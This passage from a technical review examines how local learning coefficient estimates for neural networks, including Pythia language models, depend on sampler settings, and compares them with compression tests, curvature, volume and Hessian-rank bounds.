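Urdshals and colleagues repeated the comparison with other ways of compressing or disturbing the models, again allowing a loss increase of 0.5.

| Test | Critical value | Change as the LLC estimate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding with the best range | Levels, n_q | Rises, close to a straight line over selected checkpoints |
| Rounding with the full range | Levels, n_q | Rises, with poorer straight-line fits |
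| Factorization | Share of parameters kept | Mostly rises, but levels off late in training at 6.9 billion parameters |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Noise level, σ | Mostly falls, as expected |
| Noise of equal size for all weights | Noise level, σ | Mixed |
| Removing attention heads | None | Not compared |

In the second test, they set m to the largest weight in the model instead of searching for the best value, and the fits were poorer. They suggest that this is because the search makes rounding a better probe of the loss surface close to the trained weights. Another possible reason is that, without the search, a single extreme weight sets the rounding spacing for all the others.

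Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. Urdshals and colleagues took the singular value decomposition of selected matrices and discarded a fixed fraction of the singular values. Keeping 250 of the 1,000 singular values of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix leaves 500,250 numbers instead of a million. They avoided factorizing the first and last layers, consecutive layers, and the large matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back. Those token matrices hold most of the parameters in the small models, so the share of parameters kept is always close to 1 and can't vary much. They suggest that the largest model's curve levelled off because late checkpoints had their sharp bend at a loss increase of 1 to 1.5, well above the limit of 0.5.

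The pruning experiment set the weights of randomly chosen attention heads to zero, then retrained the model for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. The loss curves were too jagged for a critical value to mean much. Some heads matter far more than others, so choosing them at random may have caused the jaggedness.

The two noise tests differ only in the scale of the noise. Noise proportional to each weight gave the expected relation, but noise of equal size for all weights did not do so consistently. Urdshals and colleagues think this is probably because the weights change in size during training.

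### A shared rise with training

The LLC estimate and the critical n_q both rise during training, so a shared trend could produce the straight-line fits. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the critical n_q against the training step and got curves of similar shape, which they note is expected if the LLC rises with training. Xu Ouyang and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that low-bit quantization favours undertrained language models. The fits don't test whether the LLC estimate predicts anything that the training step does not.

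Comparing changes between neighbouring checkpoints would remove much of the shared trend. Ji and colleagues did this for a related question in the billion-parameter model. They measured the curvature of the loss for each of 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) at all 154 checkpoints, using strings of nested brackets that the model had to close correctly. They also measured each component's causal effect, meaning how much the model's predictions changed when they removed its output.

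Across training, a component's curvature and its causal effect had a median rank correlation of 0.59. Controlling for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step reduced this to 0.15. Changes between neighbouring checkpoints had a higher correlation of 0.51 under the same controls. But the correlation was still 0.50 after replacing each component's own causal effect with the median effect of all components, so nearly all of the apparent match came from a trend across the whole model. Nobody appears to have applied the same controls to the compression results.

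*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) varies size and training time separately, using quantization and pruning to compress Pythia models of three sizes at three stages of training. LLC estimates for the same checkpoints could show whether adding the LLC to size and training stage improves predictions of compressibility, provided the sampler's settings were comparable across sizes.

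A forecast would also be stronger evidence than a fit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective, because researchers match changes in the estimate to known events only after training. The compression results have the same limitation, which would be easy to overcome by fitting the line on checkpoints up to step 40,000, then predicting the critical n_q at step 90,000 from the LLC estimate and, separately, from the training step.

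At step 90,000, the 14-million-parameter model had a very large LLC estimate, and the quantization procedure failed on the same checkpoint. This is weak evidence that a high LLC makes a model hard to compress, since a smooth trend would not explain why both problems appeared at the same checkpoint. However, Urdshals and colleagues suspect that training had become unstable by then, and instability could have caused both.

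### Three hundred bits for 6.9 billion weights

The theory also predicts a particular relation between the two quantities. Suppose the grid spacing is h, so that each grid cell has a volume of about h^d in a model with d weights. For the cell around the solution to fit inside the low-loss region, its volume must be no larger than that region's, which is about ε^λ. The coarsest acceptable spacing is then h = ε^(λ/d). The number of levels is proportional to 1/h, so the number of bits per weight is

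b = log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

According to this formula, log n_q should rise linearly with λ, so n_q should rise exponentially. Urdshals and colleagues fitted straight lines to n_q. The high R² doesn't show which relation is correct, because a straight line fits an exponential curve well over a limited range. For example, if n_q grew exponentially and tripled over the whole range, a straight line fitted at evenly spaced values of λ would still have an R² of 0.98.

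A much bigger problem is that the formula gives far too few bits. At the limit of ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. With λ = 300 and 6.9 billion weights, that is about 0.00000004 bits per weight, or 300 bits for the entire model. In the test, the smallest usable n_q is 4, which allows only the values −m, 0 and m. By the same count, this takes 2 bits per weight, or 13.8 billion bits for the model. The smallest value the test could measure is therefore about 46 million times larger than the formula's result.

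More accurate LLC estimates could not close this gap. The true LLC cannot exceed d/2, so at ε = 0.5 the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, even for a model with no degeneracy.

The formula leaves out the constant c in the volume law, V(ε) ≈ cε^λ. This constant adds −(1/d) log₂ c to the bits per weight, which in principle could account for all of the missing bits. But if c stayed the same during training, an increase of 300 in the LLC would change n_q by only a few parts in a hundred million, too little to see. The critical n_q varied visibly between checkpoints, so if the LLC estimates are even roughly correct, most of that variation must come from c. The constant depends on how steeply the loss curves, which the LLC was designed not to measure.

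The estimates could instead be millions of times too low and still be proportional to the true LLC. That would preserve the correlation, but the compression tests don't show that this is true. The formula is also for small tolerances, and a loss increase of 0.5 may be too large.

### Curvature relative to the size of the weights

A simple calculation shows how curvature could produce the quantization results. Rounding to a grid with spacing Δ moves each weight by a roughly random amount between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, which has a variance of Δ²/12. If T is the trace of the Hessian, the average increase in loss is about Δ²T/24. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for the number of levels gives

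critical n_q ≈ 2 + m√(T/3).

The calculation ignores weights outside the range and assumes that the loss rises quadratically. Under these assumptions, a model becomes harder to round when its curvature grows or its weights spread over a wider range, even if its LLC stays the same.

Ji and colleagues separated these effects by measuring the curvature in two ways. One used a fixed unit of displacement for each group of weights throughout training, and the other used the typical size of the weights at the current checkpoint as the unit. The two units coincide at the last checkpoint by construction. The table gives the curvature measure, half the trace, for three components.

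| Component | Unit of displacement | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 2 | Fixed | 0.344 | 0.204 | 0.243 | 0.506 |
| MLP in layer 2 | Current weight size | 0.053 | 0.123 | 0.345 | 0.506 |
| MLP in layer 11 | Fixed | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.057 | 0.161 |
| MLP in layer 11 | Current weight size | 0.019 | 0.046 | 0.106 | 0.161 |
| Head 4 in layer 7 | Fixed | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
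| Head 4 in layer 7 | Current weight size | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.050 |

Relative to the current weights, curvature rose at each of these steps in six of the seven components measured both ways. In fixed units, it fell between steps 2,000 and 8,000 in six of the seven and was higher again by the end of training.

This pattern matches the two noise tests. If curvature relative to the weights keeps rising, a model should tolerate less proportional noise as it trains. If curvature in fixed units falls and then rises, its tolerance for equal noise should rise and then fall. Rounding resembles proportional noise because the best range m depends on how widely the weights spread. Curvature and weight size may therefore be enough to explain the increase in the critical n_q. The match is only suggestive, since the curvature comes from seven components of one model on a bracket task, while Urdshals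 and colleagues disturbed whole models and measured their loss on ordinary text.

The rise in the LLC estimate is harder to explain this way. The sampler's pull acts on absolute distances, so if the estimate reflected only total curvature, it should have followed the fixed-unit pattern and fallen at first. The rise may come from the adaptive steps or from how far the sampler travelled from the trained weights. It may also reflect a real change in degeneracy.

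Urdshals and colleagues reasonably regard the compression results as an independent check that the estimates capture something meaningful about complexity. Rounding a model uses no sampler, so errors specific to SGLD can't directly produce a high critical n_q, and an estimate that was mostly noise would not have tracked the results of several compression methods. They acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. The check supports the view that models with higher estimates are easier to damage, at least within one training run, but it doesn't support the numerical values or comparisons between sizes.

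### Estimates for single components

Ji and colleagues also estimated the LLC of each component in the billion-parameter model on the bracket task. They compared the perturbed model's predictions with those of the original checkpoint, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. Furman and Lau had done much the same for linear networks. Ji and colleagues accepted only perturbations that left the predictions almost unchanged.

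At the end of training, the rank correlation between the 144 components' LLC estimates and their causal effects was 0.64. For brackets in natural text, it was only 0.16. The components that handle brackets had been identified on artificial strings, and the model may use others in natural text.

Close to the trained weights, the estimates depended almost entirely on the curvature of the loss. Ji and colleagues calculated what each estimate would be if the loss were exactly quadratic, and the next term, which rises as the fourth power of distance, typically changed this value by about 0.03 per cent. In this range, the estimate is in effect a count of the directions in which the loss is steep.

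The number of steep directions was more specific to individual components than total curvature was. Changes in this number correlated at 0.40 with changes in a component's own causal effect, but at only 0.13 with changes in the median effect of all components. For the 26 components that Ji and colleagues identified as part of the bracket circuit, however, the correlation was only 0.09. They conclude that these components become more important by acting more strongly along directions that already matter, which increases total curvature but not the number of steep directions.

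Components can also overlap, so the estimate for a group may not equal the sum of the separate estimates. For the eight attention heads in the first layer, the group estimate was 5.8 per cent below the sum.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses the same kind of sampling on language models to measure susceptibilities rather than the LLC. A susceptibility measures how strongly the loss on a particular token varies together with a quantity measured on one attention head as the sampler perturbs the weights. In 2026, George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Daniel Murfet applied susceptibilities to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, a network trained to score a language model's answers. Published LLC values for whole language models still appear to stop at 6.9 billion parameters. They also appear to come only from models without fine-tuning, apart from the small models that Hennick and De Baerdemacker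 trained for another 1,000 steps.

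## How far the sampler's settings decide the number

Estimates of the same network's local learning coefficient can differ greatly if the sampler's settings differ. The effect of each setting is easiest to calculate when the loss is exactly quadratic.

### The pull and the steep directions

Suppose that moving a distance xᵢ in direction i raises the loss by ½hᵢxᵢ², where hᵢ is the curvature. A perfect sampler then draws xᵢ from a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ), so direction i raises the loss by ½hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ) on average. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives the estimate:

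λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ).

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives a more general formula that reduces to this one when the loss has zero gradient at the starting point.

The true LLC of this loss is half the number of directions with positive curvature, however small that curvature is. The estimate is roughly half the number of directions with curvature above γ/nβ, the value at which a direction adds 1/4 to the estimate instead of 1/2. For the Pythia models (γ = 300, nβ = 30), this cutoff is 10.

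The cutoff is gradual, so shallow directions can still contribute most of the estimate if there are enough of them. A loss with 100 directions of curvature 1,000, 10,000 of curvature 1, and a million of curvature 0.01 has a true LLC of 505,050. At the Pythia settings, a perfect sampler would return about 1,000, with only 50 coming from the 100 steep directions. Reducing γ from 300 to 30 would raise the estimate to about 7,500.

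If the pull γ outweighs the loss in nearly every direction, the formula simplifies to nβ/(2γ) times the total curvature, so making γ ten times larger divides the estimate by ten. This may be why Cullen and colleagues found a log-linear relation between γ and the final estimate at each step size they tried.

### The length of the chain

A real chain starts at the trained parameters and needs time to spread out. With step size ε, its variance in direction i after s steps is a fraction

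1 − exp(−εs(nβhᵢ + γ))

of the final value. If the pull is negligible, a plain SGLD chain of T steps therefore measures only directions with curvature above about 2/(εTnβ). A direction at that curvature reaches 86 per cent of its full contribution by the last step, and one with a tenth of that curvature reaches 18 per cent.

The table gives both cutoffs for several published experiments. The larger of the two matters more.

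| Network | Cutoff from the pull, γ/nβ | Cutoff from chain length, 2/(εTnβ) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deep linear networks | 0.00001 | 0.03 |
| ResNet18, learning rate and momentum | 0.0002 | 0.7 |
| ResNet18, L2 penalty | 0.0002 | 4 |
| Modular addition with squared units | 0.17 | 1 |
| Two-layer language model (γ = 100) | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 10 | 0.3 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 10 | 220 |

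Curvature depends on the units of the loss, so a cutoff of 1 means different things for squared error and cross-entropy. The Pythia figures are only a rough guide, because the sampler used for them adapted each weight's steps to its recent gradients.

The cutoff of 0.03 probably did little harm in the linear networks. Their inputs ranged from −10 to 10, which gives a mean square of 33, and at most of their solutions each direction is either flat or fairly steep. A chain that ignores everything below 0.03 can still count the steep directions correctly. Real networks usually have many directions with small but nonzero curvature, and the linear networks don't test how well the sampler handles them.

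The step size also sets an upper limit on the curvatures a plain chain can handle, because the chain becomes unstable in any direction with curvature above about 4/(εnβ). This limit is 2T times the lower cutoff, so a chain of 100 steps can cover at most a 200-fold range of curvatures, compared with a 100,000-fold range for 50,000 steps.

Close to the upper limit, a direction adds too much. With a negligible pull, it contributes

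½ / (1 − εnβh/4)

instead of 1/2. Cai measured this effect in a model with one parameter and a loss of u², where the true LLC is 1/2. At two step sizes, the formula gives 0.526 and 0.556, and the measured averages were 0.528 and 0.555. Steps that are too large can therefore raise the estimate well before the chain diverges.

### What this means for comparing model sizes

In a completely flat direction, only the pull limits the chain, which takes about 2/(εγ) steps to settle. At the Pythia settings, the chains are too short to settle in such a direction for models with a billion parameters or more. The models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters need about 220 steps and the 6.9-billion-parameter model needs about 2,200, but their chains ran for only 100. The 14-million-parameter model needs about 7 steps and the models with 160 and 410 million need about 67, and their chains ran for 200.

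As a result, a larger model could get a much lower estimate than a smaller one with identical curvatures. With plain SGLD, a direction of curvature 10 would add 0.25 to the estimate by the end of the run in every model below a billion parameters. It would add 0.21 in the models with 1 and 1.4 billion, 0.11 in the one with 2.8 billion and 0.04 in the largest.

The estimates all being in the hundreds is therefore little evidence about how the LLC changes with model size. A large model may have many more steep directions than a small one, most of them left out of the estimate because of the higher cutoff. The largest model's chains would need about 67,000 steps to spread as far as the smallest model's. At the reported speed of 3.5 hours per 100 steps, one estimate would take 97 days on the same processor.

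Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids most of this problem, but curvature still affects the estimate. Doubling every curvature in the earlier example leaves the true LLC at 505,050 but raises the estimate from about 1,000 to 1,900. With an adaptive sampler, the actual step size can also change between checkpoints, even if the nominal step size is constant.

### Temperature as resolution

The inverse temperature β affects the estimate even without a pull. Consider a single parameter x with the loss

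L(x) = 0.005x² + x⁴.

The true LLC is 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. Further out, the fourth-power term dominates, and a loss of x⁴ alone would have an LLC of 1/4. A perfect sampler would return about 0.25 at nβ = 30 and 0.39 at nβ = 72,000, and would approach 0.5 only at much higher nβ. When nβ is low, the sampler moves so far from zero that the quadratic term barely affects the estimate.

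Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet explained this effect mathematically in 2025. According to Urdshals and colleagues' summary, Chen and Murfet proved that temperature acts as a "resolution dial" on the loss landscape, so the sampler in effect draws from a truncated distribution. Estimates at different temperatures therefore measure different things, though a low-resolution estimate can still be informative, since the coarse shape of a basin may matter more for a network's behaviour than its finest details.

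Urdshals and colleagues list the effect of temperature as one of three problems in current practice, along with gaps in the theory of SGLD and unrealistic estimates for large networks.

The theory lacks a proof, and plain SGLD may even diverge on some networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem that its full-data version diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the theorem applies to every linear network with at least two layers. Accurate estimates from such networks therefore cannot depend on the sampler's long-run behaviour, and running a chain for longer is not guaranteed to improve them.

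Urdshals and colleagues deal with the temperature problem by comparing only checkpoints of the same model. They hypothesize that β does not distort these comparisons. They could test this by measuring one model's curve at several values of β and checking whether the checkpoints keep the same order.

### SGLD against a sampler that corrects its errors

SGLD introduces errors by computing gradients on small batches and taking steps of finite size. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) uses the whole data set for every gradient and rejects some steps to correct the error from finite step size. Lau and colleagues compared the two on a small ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units. They chose the network's weights at random and used its own outputs as the correct answers, so the sampler started at an exact minimum.

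SGLD and a second sampler gave similar estimates of the local learning coefficient at every data set size tested, from 100 to 100,000 examples. SGLD was much faster, especially on the larger data sets. Both samplers used a step size of 10⁻⁵ and β = 1/log n, and SGLD used batches of 32 with γ = 1.

This is good evidence that small batches did not distort the estimate in this network, but weaker evidence that either estimate was correct, because the network's true LLC is unknown and the two methods can share an error. At this step size, a flat direction takes about 200,000 steps to settle with γ = 1. Lau and colleagues do not give the number of steps. If both chains were too short, both would miss the same shallow directions.

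### Rescaling a network without changing its function

In the rescaling test on small ReLU networks, the estimate stayed constant over eight orders of magnitude. Lau and colleagues calculated a separate step size for each layer from the rescaling factor, because the ordinary sampler would have needed impractically small steps, and they computed the loss on the full data set. The result shows that an estimator can be invariant if its steps match the scale of each layer. In a real network, nobody knows the right scales in advance, so the sampler has to estimate them as it runs.

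(The update rule that they print multiplies the gradient by the layer's scale but leaves the noise unchanged. A correct sampler of this type must scale the noise as well, so either the formula contains a misprint or the test used a different distribution from the intended one.)

Adjusting the step sizes does not make the pull toward the trained weights invariant to rescaling the weights. If nβh = 100 in some direction and γ = 1, that direction adds 0.495 to the estimate. Making that layer's weights ten times larger divides the curvature by 100, and the direction then adds only 0.25, although the network computes the same function. The estimate can stay constant only if the pull is negligible or changes with the weights. Lau and colleagues do not report the value of γ for this test.

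### The acceptance check

Lau and colleagues recommend tuning the step size by checking acceptance with MALA's formula on only a fraction of the steps, such as one in twenty. Their written advice for when average acceptance falls outside 0.9 to 0.95 is backwards, because they recommend a larger step when acceptance is too low and a smaller one when it is too high. Low acceptance means that the steps cause large numerical errors, as they explain just before, so the step should be smaller. High acceptance means that a larger step would be safe and would save computing time.

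Checking the acceptance probability detects only steps that are too large. A chain with tiny steps would have an acceptance probability close to 1 and still give an estimate that is far too low, because the chain had hardly moved. Inspecting the recorded loss can also miss this error, because the loss may look level once the steep directions have settled, even though many shallow directions are still slowly raising it.

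### How researchers choose the settings

Researchers have no standard procedure for choosing the settings, and some choose them separately for each experiment. Across five experiments, Lakkapragada used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003, γ values of 1 or 5, and between 400 and 2,000 steps. These differences make estimates from different experiments hard to compare.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a more systematic search for settings for the same kind of sampler. The researchers tried many combinations of step size, nβ and γ on several checkpoints. If none worked, they increased the batch size or the number of steps. They then ran the chosen settings on every checkpoint and inspected the recorded losses. They leave testing the procedure's robustness to future work.

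The sampler can also be calibrated on a model whose LLC is known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports choosing a range of settings that gave accurate LLC estimates in a deep linear network. The adaptive sampler RMSPropSGLD outperformed plain SGLD, as it had for Hitchcock and Hoogland, and two of its internal settings made little difference within a certain range. The researchers then used the chosen settings to measure how individual training examples influence the same linear network, so the architecture and data matched those used for calibration. These settings may work much less well on a transformer, whose curvatures can be very different.

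### Measuring variance instead of the mean

The usual estimator needs the loss at the trained parameters as a baseline, which is a problem partway through training. In 2019 Toru Imai proposed an estimator that needs no baseline. The gamma distribution behind the usual method has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the sampled loss by (nβ)² also gives λ. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change this estimate.

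The loss varies from batch to batch even when the parameters stay the same. Cai removes this noise by evaluating each sampled network on many batches, measuring how much the results differ, and subtracting that contribution from the total variance.

In the toy model with loss u², finite steps raise the value this estimator should return from 0.5 to 0.554. The uncorrected variance gave 6.83, and the corrected variance gave 0.58. For the loss u²v², whose true LLC is also 1/2, even an ideal sampler at the chosen settings would return only 0.42, and the corrected estimate was 0.43. The method can therefore recover the value implied by the settings, which may differ from the LLC.

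Cai then trained five small networks on handwritten digits and ran the estimators at checkpoints. The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Epoch | Usual estimate | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. Between epochs 40 and 100, the curve fell without the correction but rose in all five networks with it. The correction takes a lot of compute because it requires 512 batches of 64 images for each sampled network.

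The corrected numbers still depended strongly on how far the sampler could move. Cai repeated the measurements at four widths of the sampling region. At epoch 100, the estimate rose from 70 at the narrowest width to 228, 564 and 894 at the widest, which was eight times as wide and equivalent to a pull 64 times weaker. The late rise was more robust, appearing in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width.

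The rise may come from a constant slope in the loss rather than from curvature or degeneracy, because such a slope raises the variance estimate by exactly as much as it lowers the usual one. After Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss, the late increase remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. Cai therefore treats the result as a measurement at a chosen scale, not an estimate of the LLC.

The variance method gives shallow directions even less weight than the usual estimate does. A quadratic direction that adds ½r to the usual estimate adds ½r² to the variance estimate. At the cutoff γ/nβ, where r = 1/2, it adds 1/8 instead of 1/4.

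### Measuring the volume itself

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the volume around a network rather than how fast that volume shrinks. They pick a random direction, move along it from the trained weights until the network's behaviour has changed by a fixed amount, and record the distance. In a network with d parameters, the volume is proportional to the dth power of this distance, averaged over directions.

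In a network with millions of parameters, a few very flat directions account for almost the entire average, and random sampling is extremely unlikely to find them. The simple method therefore usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose use gradient information that the Adam optimizer already stores to sample flatter directions more often, then correct for the uneven sampling. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so when two versions of the method disagree, the larger volume is probably more accurate.

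For the Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability that random initial weights would match the trained model's behaviour is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. Two models match if their average KL divergence, a measure of how far their predictions differ, is below 0.01. This probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. The measured volume may still be much too small, and the random starting distribution gives a very low probability to any trained weight that has grown far beyond its initial size.

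Measuring the volume at two tolerances would in principle also give the LLC, but the errors would be too large. If the LLC were 300, a tenfold change in the tolerance would change the volume's exponent of 360 million by only 300, less than one part in a million.

The method is more useful as an independent check on trends, because it uses no Langevin sampler. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume shrinks during language model training and that networks which overfit occupy smaller volumes. Both results agree with the usual reading of the LLC estimates. But the method measures the volume at one tolerance, and that volume depends on curvature as well as degeneracy, so the results don't show that the LLC itself changed.

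### Bounds from the Hessian

The post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* avoids sampling altogether. The rank of the Hessian is the number of directions with nonzero curvature at the minimum. Each of these adds 1/2 to the LLC. In every other direction the loss can rise at most as a fourth power, which adds up to 1/4. For d parameters and rank R, this gives

R/2 ≤ λ ≤ R/2 + (d − R)/4.

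The lower bound was already known, and the post proves the upper one. For the 5-gon in the toy model of superposition, with 18 parameters and a rank of 14, the LLC must lie between 7 and 8. The exact value is 7 and the sampled estimate was 7.71, so checking the estimate against the bounds alone would not have revealed the error.

The bounds are close together only when few directions are flat. A network with a million parameters and a rank of 10,000 could have an LLC between 5,000 and 252,500. Computed curvatures are also rarely exactly zero, so someone has to choose an explicit cutoff below which to ignore them. In the sampler, γ/nβ sets a similar cutoff implicitly.

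### The missing benchmark

No published study appears to have compared several samplers on nonlinear networks with known LLCs. The MALA test comes closest, but it has no exact value to compare with. Such a comparison is possible, because the LLC is known exactly for three of the polygons in the toy model of superposition, and Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for networks with squared units. Researchers could also use these networks to test how well samplers work along shallow directions, by varying the curvature while keeping the LLC fixed.

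### Which findings other groups have repeated

Repeating a result with a different network and sampler makes it less likely that particular settings produced it. The table lists published repeats of the main findings, though there may be others. A repeat counts as independent if none of its authors has co-written any of these studies with a member of the original team.

| Finding | First report | Repeats | Where it has been tested | Independent repeat |
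|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates are close to exact values in linear networks | Lau and colleagues | Hitchcock and Hoogland; Lakkapragada | Networks with up to about 100 million parameters | Yes, but about 13 per cent too low |
| Solutions with lower loss have higher estimates in toy models of superposition | Chen and colleagues | Neubauer and Assis | Two kinds of input | Yes |
| The estimate grows in proportion to p for modular addition | Panickssery and Vaintrob | Cullen and colleagues | Two architectures | Yes |
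| The estimate grows as p² for memorized random tables | Panickssery and Vaintrob | None | One family of networks | No |
| The estimate rises and then falls during grokking | Bereska and colleagues | Cullen and colleagues | Modular addition only, two architectures | Yes |
| Higher learning rates give lower estimates | Lau and colleagues | Cullen and colleagues found a lower peak; Hennick and De Baerdemacker found little correlation | Image classifiers and modular addition | Mixed results |
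| Smaller batches and higher momentum give lower estimates | Lau and colleagues | None clear | ResNet18 | No |
| Plateaus in the estimate mark stages of learning | Hoogland and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, in part | Small transformers for language and regression | No |
| The estimate can fall while predictions improve, outside grokking | Hoogland and colleagues | Urdshals and Urdshals | Regression and list sorting | No |
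| Complexity rises over most of language model training | Hoogland and colleagues | Urdshals and colleagues; Scherlis and Belrose | Two-layer models and Pythia | Yes, using volume instead of the LLC |
| Memorizing becomes more complex than ridge regression at about 6 to 16 tasks | Carroll and colleagues | None | One architecture, one random seed | No |
| Checkpoints with higher estimates are harder to compress | Urdshals and colleagues | None | Nine Pythia models | No |
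| RMSPropSGLD is more reliable than plain SGLD | Hitchcock and Hoogland | *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* | Linear networks only | No |
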